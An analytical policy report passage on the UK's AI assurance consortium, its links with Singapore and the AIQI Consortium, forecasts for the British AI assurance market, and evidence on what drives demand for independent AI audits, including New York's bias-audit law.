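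In November 2024, the UK and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation under which their AI safety institutes would do joint research and work towards shared standards and guidance. The memorandum does not appear to make either country's certificates or professional qualifications valid in the other. Its value to assurers depends on whether the institutes produce tests that firms in both countries use.

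Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to help develop common methods. It paired assurance providers with organisations using generative AI. The Consortium could adapt this idea by having a British and a Singaporean assurer test the same system separately. Different conclusions would show that the two countries could not yet rely on each other's reports.

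### The AIQI Consortium

DSIT wanted the UK consortium to work closely with the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium (AIQI), a separate international body. AIQI grew out of a May 2024 summit at Mansion House in London. UKAS organised the summit with the TIC Council, the global association for companies that test, inspect and certify, according to BINDT's *Accredited testing, inspection and certification sector is key to providing confidence*. At the summit, the Lord Mayor of London led an agreement on the importance of standards, testing and accreditation for AI, called the Walbrook Accord. UKAS and the TIC Council then set up AIQI to put the accord into practice.

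The AIQI Consortium now includes organisations from more than 25 countries, which take part voluntarily. Australia's accreditation body, NATA (2025), joined in February 2025. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025) joined in June but has since closed, and its website directs visitors to a new global accreditation organisation.

Adam Leon Smith, one of the two independent experts on the UK's Consortium, chairs AIQI. He is also deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair*. In an article for UKAS, Smith wrote that AIQI aims to make AI testing more consistent between countries, support mutual recognition of AI certificates and establish skills frameworks for the people who assess AI.

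The last of these overlaps with the UK Consortium's own work. UKAS and Smith belong to both groups, so they are well placed to keep the two from producing incompatible frameworks. AIQI is also developing a "product-centered" assurance framework with concrete requirements for AI systems, according to its *Current AIQI Work Programs*. This framework could cover some of what DSIT left out when it excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap.

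AIQI cannot make a government accept a foreign certificate, but it can help national bodies agree on what a certificate should cover. Governments usually need that agreement before they will recognise one another's certificates. AIQI also lobbies to get standards and accreditation bodies involved in discussions of AI regulation. It describes itself as independent and non-commercial, but the TIC Council's members would get more business if regulators relied on certification. Governments should therefore treat AIQI's advice on how to certify AI as expert, but allow for this commercial interest when it advises them on whether to require certification.

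### Can the UK lead?

At the launch, BCS hoped for a British community of practice "ready to lead at a global level" (*Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). DSIT saw an opportunity for the UK to be a world leader in assurance services. UKAS helped found AIQI, which is evidence of UK influence. The UK also started work early on an AI assurance profession, and other countries may copy a skills framework that works.

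A supplier that sells in both London and Dublin must comply with the EU's AI Act, while the UK's framework will be voluntary. The supplier will therefore ask its auditor to check compliance with the Act first. If the British framework calls for different records or tests, the supplier has to pay for both sets or ignore the British ones. EU rules could thus decide much of what British assurers do, even for British companies.

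International standards only partly help UK assurance gain recognition in the EU. UKAS and AIQI have put much of their effort into ISO/IEC 42001, but only harmonised European standards give a provider the EU AI Act's presumption of compliance, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. BSI remains a member of the European standards organisations, so British experts can help write the harmonised standards. However, under EU law, only national standards bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area can make the formal decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

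EU law also requires more access to information than UK law does. If the supplier builds its CV-screening system on another company's AI model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will get. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. An outside auditor gets no access of her own, but the supplier will have more to show her. The Consortium can only recommend that companies make such agreements.

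The EU's influence has limits. An auditor who checked the CV-screening system only against the AI Act could miss a breach of the UK's Equality Act, and a British supplier with no EU customers can ignore the AI Act. Because the EU leaves most listed uses to self-assessment, it has not settled how an outside auditor should test a recruitment system or what qualifications the auditor should have. The UK has a realistic chance to lead on these questions.

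The Consortium could make its skills framework useful in both the UK and the EU by matching each skill to the EU AI Act requirement it helps an assurer check, and marking where British law differs. Its first-year deliverables are due about six months before the Act's rules on recruitment systems apply. An optional module on the EU's data requirements would probably help British assurers' exports more in those six months than a general recommendation on interoperability would.

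## Market forecasts and what would make firms buy assurance

The announcement that launched the Consortium contained two forecasts for the UK's AI assurance market, one about three times the other. Both start from an estimate of £1.01 billion for 2024. BCS wrote that by 2035 the market could reach £18.8 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. Sue Daley of techUK thought the market could grow "six-fold over the next decade", which would make it about £6 billion.

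### What the £1.01 billion includes

The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimate. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government gave the firm a £159,725 contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, so the figure for 2024 probably uses older data.

Frontier counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees. DSIT divides the firms into four groups:

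- 84 specialists, for which assurance is part of the core business
- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which also sell other things
- 33 in-house adopters, apparently firms that use AI and check it themselves

Only one firm in six is therefore a specialist. Specialists produce about £0.36 billion of the total, so almost two-thirds of the market comes from firms that mainly do something else.

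Frontier had to estimate how much of those other firms' work was assurance. DSIT's main report gives the totals, and an annex explains the method. Specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people in the other 215 firms, an average of two or three each. That seems low if the diversified firms include the big accountancy and consulting groups.

The 2025 roadmap gives two different figures for the number of AI assurance companies. In the foreword, the minister refers to "over 524 companies", but in the introduction DSIT says its 2024 analysis found "161 UK-based assurance firms". The smaller number may leave out developers or foreign-owned firms, but DSIT does not explain the difference.

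DSIT also thinks the number of specialist firms has grown quickly, because an official 2023 study of the whole AI sector found only 17. Some of the apparent growth may come from looking harder, since a study devoted to assurance will find firms that a general one misses.

No newer count of assurance firms seems to exist, but the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* has newer figures for the AI sector as a whole. The sector's gross value added rose from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024, and its workforce grew from about 65,000 to 86,000. Assurance may have grown just as fast, but there is no published evidence that it did.

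### The two forecasts for 2035

| | Smaller forecast | Larger forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Assumption | Growth continues at the rate of the last five years | Barriers to AI adoption fall |
| Growth needed each year from 2024 | 18.5% | 30.5% |
| Workers needed, at 2024 output per worker | 81,000 | 234,000 |
| Used at the launch by | techUK, rounded to "six-fold" | BCS |

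The smaller forecast extrapolates an existing trend. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says the market could reach £6.53 billion "even if many of the current market barriers persist". But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in his foreword to DSIT's report that the market could pass that figure "if action is taken". Daley attached a similar condition at the launch. Both presented growth that Frontier expected anyway as a result of good policy. On Frontier's reasoning, the Consortium could take credit only for growth beyond £6.53 billion.

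The larger forecast is harder to assess because DSIT gave no source for it in the roadmap, and no assumptions beyond the condition about barriers. Frontier does not mention it in its summary of its own study, and neither does DSIT in the main 2024 report. It may come from a more optimistic scenario in Frontier's annex, but DSIT doesn't say so. Others have still repeated the number, including Knack and colleagues, who cite the roadmap for it in their study of defence.

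The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a similar number in 2024. It estimated that the global market could be worth $276 billion by 2030 and that British firms could earn over £18 billion a year from it. That forecast is for a date five years earlier than the roadmap's, and nothing in the roadmap connects the two.

The £18.8 billion forecast is almost five times what DSIT says the UK's mature cyber security assurance industry is worth today. Reaching it would take nearly three times as many people as the entire AI sector employed in 2024, unless each person produced much more, which better AI tools might make possible. But the AI sector doubled its GVA in a single year, so growth of 30% a year is not absurd. Without the assumptions behind the forecast, nobody can check it or work out later why it was wrong.

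Using the larger forecast to justify the Consortium is also problematic. Ministers argue that assurance will lead more firms to adopt AI, but in the forecast, firms appear to need more assurance because they use more AI once barriers to adoption fall. Even if the market reached £18.8 billion, this would not show that assurance had lowered those barriers.

The economy gains from assurance when it prevents failures or lets firms use good systems they would otherwise have been afraid to use. Neither forecast measures those gains. A large assurance market is not a benefit in itself, because the money assurers earn is a cost to the firms that hire them. If every employer had to buy a useless audit, the assurance industry would grow and the economy would be no better off.

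Frontier also estimated that current potential demand exceeds the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate shows little more than that the market has room to grow.

### What business leaders knew in 2024

DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders is the nearest thing to a baseline for demand. The consultancy DG Cities ran it online across seven industries. Almost all respondents (98%) were familiar with risk assessments, but only 61% knew of conformity assessments and 37% of model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works. Limited understanding of the regulatory approach in the UK and other countries was a problem for 43% of firms.

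These figures measure awareness, and DSIT did not report how many of the firms had ever paid an outside assurer or how much they had paid. People also tend to overstate their familiarity with practices that sound sensible, such as risk assessments. If the government repeats the survey, it should ask about purchases, because a firm can know about bias audits without buying one.

Frontier explains why a well-informed firm might still not pay for assurance. One of the four market barriers it identifies is a positive externality, a benefit that goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a bias audit of the CV-screening system costs the employer £10,000. If the audit leads to fairer scores, much of the benefit goes to applicants whom the system would have wrongly rejected. The employer also gains from better hires and a lower risk of being sued, but it will compare the £10,000 only with its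 own gains.

Frontier proposed five kinds of policy, one of which was incentives for firms to take up assurance. In the roadmap, DSIT acted on some of the others, including a consortium and research funding, but offered firms almost no incentive to buy assurance, so that incentive has to come from elsewhere.

### New York's bias-audit law

The most obvious way to create demand for assurance is to require it by law, and New York City has tried this for screening tools like the employer's. Under Local Law 144, which came into force in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is being used. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

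The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, the ratio that the four-fifths rule tests. For women in the earlier example, it would be 0.67. The employer would have to publish that number but could keep using the system, because the law sets no minimum. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students pose as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

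The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have posted a report that the students did not find. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies if the tool's score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV-screening system's score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's opinion 40% therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same system and weights the two equally does not. An outsider cannot tell from their websites which one the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can establish whether an employer without a report has done anything wrong.

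The published results were suspiciously good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them, since doing so could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more.

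Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published up to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

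The audits were also poor. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools could often have failed the four-fifths rule, depending on those applicants' demographics. Some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the public could not see whether a tool had improved.

Enforcement was weak too. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical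 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law presumably most needed to reach employers that did not disclose their use of AI, but the department had particular trouble identifying their breaches, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced.

Local Law 144 created work for auditors, but much less than a duty on every employer with a screening tool should have. It is therefore a poor test of whether legal duties work in general, but it shows what a legislator would need to get right. The duty should not depend on how an employer describes its own decision-making, and a public register of audits would let anyone see who has not complied. New York could not easily regulate suppliers based elsewhere, so it put the duty on employers, who often cannot get the data. A British law could put it on any supplier that sells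 in the UK.

The law may also have reduced the use of AI. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. That was a good result if the tools were biased, but otherwise employers lost a useful product and applicants gained nothing.

Foreign laws already create some demand in Britain. DSIT cites research by a group of UK regulators suggesting that British customers increasingly look to the EU's AI Act and the New York law when choosing assurance products. However, the EU will mostly let the supplier of the CV-screening system check itself.

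### The government as a customer

The government could create demand for assurance without a new law by buying only AI systems that have been independently checked. Armilla AI's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* calls this kind of purchasing condition underused. Armilla sells AI insurance and would benefit from more assurance, but the point is hard to dispute in the UK, which seems to have no such general requirement.

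In 2024 DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that firms could use to assess how they manage AI, and hoped to build it into government purchasing "in the medium term". A supplier does not need an outside assurer to complete the questionnaire, though completing it may lead the supplier to want one.

The best British evidence on public buyers comes from defence, policing and national security, where Knack and colleagues drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies. Official policy creates demand for assurance. Interviewees found JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions, although they wanted more detail. Public bodies also bought outside help because they lacked skilled staff or did not want suppliers to assess their own systems. For instance, the police outsourced tests of live facial recognition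 to NPL, which subcontracted a private company.

But much of the demand for assurance never reaches outside firms. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few assurers to hire, so they built their own teams and still do most of the work themselves. Other buyers could not tell which assurance firms were good, so they adapted their own processes instead. The Consortium's register could help buyers identify good firms, but it would not fix slow purchasing, which one official compared to buying tanks: "you'll get one model a decade".

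A rule that public bodies must have high-risk systems assured would not be enough to support a profession of outside assurers. The rule would also have to require the assurer to be independent of both the supplier and the public body, and the public body would need a budget to pay for the assurance.

### Insurers

In theory, insurers could make assurance pay for itself. An insurer that covers a company against claims over its AI wants to know how likely those claims are, and can charge less if an audit shows that the risk is low. techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* describes how premiums could reward safer systems in this way.

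Whether this works depends on the size of the discount. Suppose the employer pays £20,000 a year for cover and the insurer offers 10% off for an audited system. The employer saves £2,000, which is not worth a £10,000 audit. An audit makes more sense for a supplier that can spread its cost over many customers, or if the insurer refuses cover without one.

Insurers are not yet well placed to set such discounts. They struggle to quantify the risk from AI and increasingly hesitate to cover it without exclusions, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD. To price the risk, they need reliable data on how AI systems fail, which assurers could help supply, so each industry is partly waiting for the other. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a 2026 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, therefore concludes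 that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", but expects it to increase demand eventually, mainly for risks that involve legal liability.

Some specialist insurers have started using AI assurance in underwriting. Armilla says it already uses evidence from outside assurers when it decides whom to cover and at what price, including evidence that a client follows ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI (Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*). An article published by LawAI, whose author works for another AI insurer, leaves open whether outside checks will fill the "trust gap" or turn into box-ticking.

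Car insurance is the usual example of insurance making a product safer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that tests cars, as a model for AI. The comparison is a good one, but the car example also depends on law. Nearly every American state requires car owners to buy liability insurance, so insurers have a steady stream of claims to pay and a strong interest in reducing them. No such requirement applies to the employer's CV-screening system.

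### Investors and reputation

The evidence on investors is the thinnest. In its account of *Going pro?*, Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* explains the argument that an audit signals to investors that a company is less likely to suffer an expensive failure. This is reasonable, since investors routinely ask for audited accounts. But none of the British research gives a figure for how many investors ask about AI assurance, or shows that having it helped a company raise money on better terms. An investor in the supplier of the CV-screening system may care much more about how fast its sales are growing than about assurance.

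There is better evidence that firms use assurance to protect their reputation. DSIT reports that most firms that use it do so for this reason. Business leaders worried mainly about AI causing physical, economic or psychological harm, which is the kind of failure that gets into the news.

That also limits the effect of reputation. A chatbot that insults customers will embarrass a company within hours, while a screening system that marks down women with gaps in their employment may go unnoticed for years, because each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. A company that cares only about its reputation would sensibly spend its money on the chatbot. DSIT found that the public, too, worried about a limited range of risks, so firms cannot clearly tell from customers' choices which risks to reduce.

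### Can demand grow without a law?

People who favour market incentives argue that firms adopt good safety practices when these give them an advantage, and that the law can follow. *Going pro?* uses the example of the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent, and the industry gradually adopted the design. Assurers could similarly develop good methods now, while governments are reluctant to legislate. A law passed before anyone knows how to do a proper bias audit would mostly produce bad audits, as happened in New York.

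The seat belt example also supports the case for regulation. According to Computer Weekly, British law required manufacturers to fit belts from 1965, drivers to wear them from 1983 and passengers from 1991. A company designed the belt, but lawmakers did not rely on drivers to wear it voluntarily. *Going pro?* also mentions Volkswagen, whose emissions scandal showed that a company can use its own standards to hide bad behaviour. The paper's interviewees thought firms had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation, particularly rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

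At a Partnership on AI workshop, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as one of the most promising ways to increase demand for assurance, and 41% chose greater transparency, such as registers of where organisations use AI and systems for reporting incidents (Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, 2026). Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. People who attend a workshop on assurance probably want more of it, so the poll is better evidence of how they rank the options than of how well any of them would work. Even the Social Market Foundation's paper, with its optimistic forecast, recommended a three-year plan for introducing mandatory standards.

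Asking who is harmed when a system fails resolves much of the disagreement. A firm that buys transcription software is harmed if the transcripts are wrong, so it has a strong reason to pay for an accuracy test. The same is true of a bank whose fraud detection misses fraud. Demand for this kind of assurance should grow as firms use more AI, with or without an assurance profession. By contrast, AI Frontiers argues that customers will not pay for enough safety in the most advanced models, because much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. The CV-screening system poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because unfair scores harm applicants most.

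The voluntary approach will probably produce a reasonable amount of testing for performance and security, but too little for fairness. Parliament could correct this by requiring audits, as New York did, or by making it easier for job applicants to find out that a system scored them and to challenge the result. The second option would give employers a reason to look for bias themselves and let them decide when an outside audit is worth the money.

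### Does assurance increase trust and adoption?

The government's case also depends on people trusting AI more once somebody has checked it. The main British evidence comes from DSIT's focus groups, whose participants looked for shortcuts such as kitemarks. This suggests a simple, well-known mark might reassure people more than a published audit. However, participants found it easier to imagine checks on safety than on fairness. One said, "With bias, it comes down to the morals that someone has."

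Participants also said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits to make, and one wanted "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". This is a good argument for independent assurers. In the market figures, however, AI developers are the largest group among the 524 suppliers counted, so a good part of the £1.01 billion may be assurance of the kind participants did not trust.

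What people say in a focus group may not predict what they do. None of the research in DSIT's main report compares people who saw a quality mark with people who did not, or firms that bought assurance with similar firms that did not. Without such a comparison, the claim that assurance leads to adoption remains a plausible theory.

Evidence from defence gives it some support. Knack and colleagues found that a lack of staff, knowledge and facilities to assure AI on a large scale was one of the most critical barriers to its wider use there. An organisation will not use an untested system if a fault in it could kill people. Yet one interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and valued it less than delivery.

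Elsewhere, a shortage of assurance does not seem to have held AI back much. The revenue of the UK's AI sector rose by 68% between 2023 and 2024, to £23.9 billion, while DSIT was describing assurance as an emerging industry with too little demand and too little supply. Some of those sales were abroad, and sales might have grown faster with better assurance, but many customers evidently bought AI without waiting for professionals to check it.

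Assurance probably matters most to cautious buyers with a lot to lose, such as hospitals, banks and the armed forces. It matters little to a small company that wants help writing emails. If that is right, the Consortium could do more for adoption by concentrating on high-stakes uses than by trying to raise trust in AI generally.

The government could test the effect of independent audits quite cheaply through Bridge AI, its scheme for matching companies with AI suppliers. The scheme could offer a free audit to a random half of the companies considering a high-stakes system. After a year, officials could compare how many companies in each half had bought a system, how many had rejected one, and how many of the systems had gone wrong. Good audits would lead some companies not to buy, and officials should count that as a success too.
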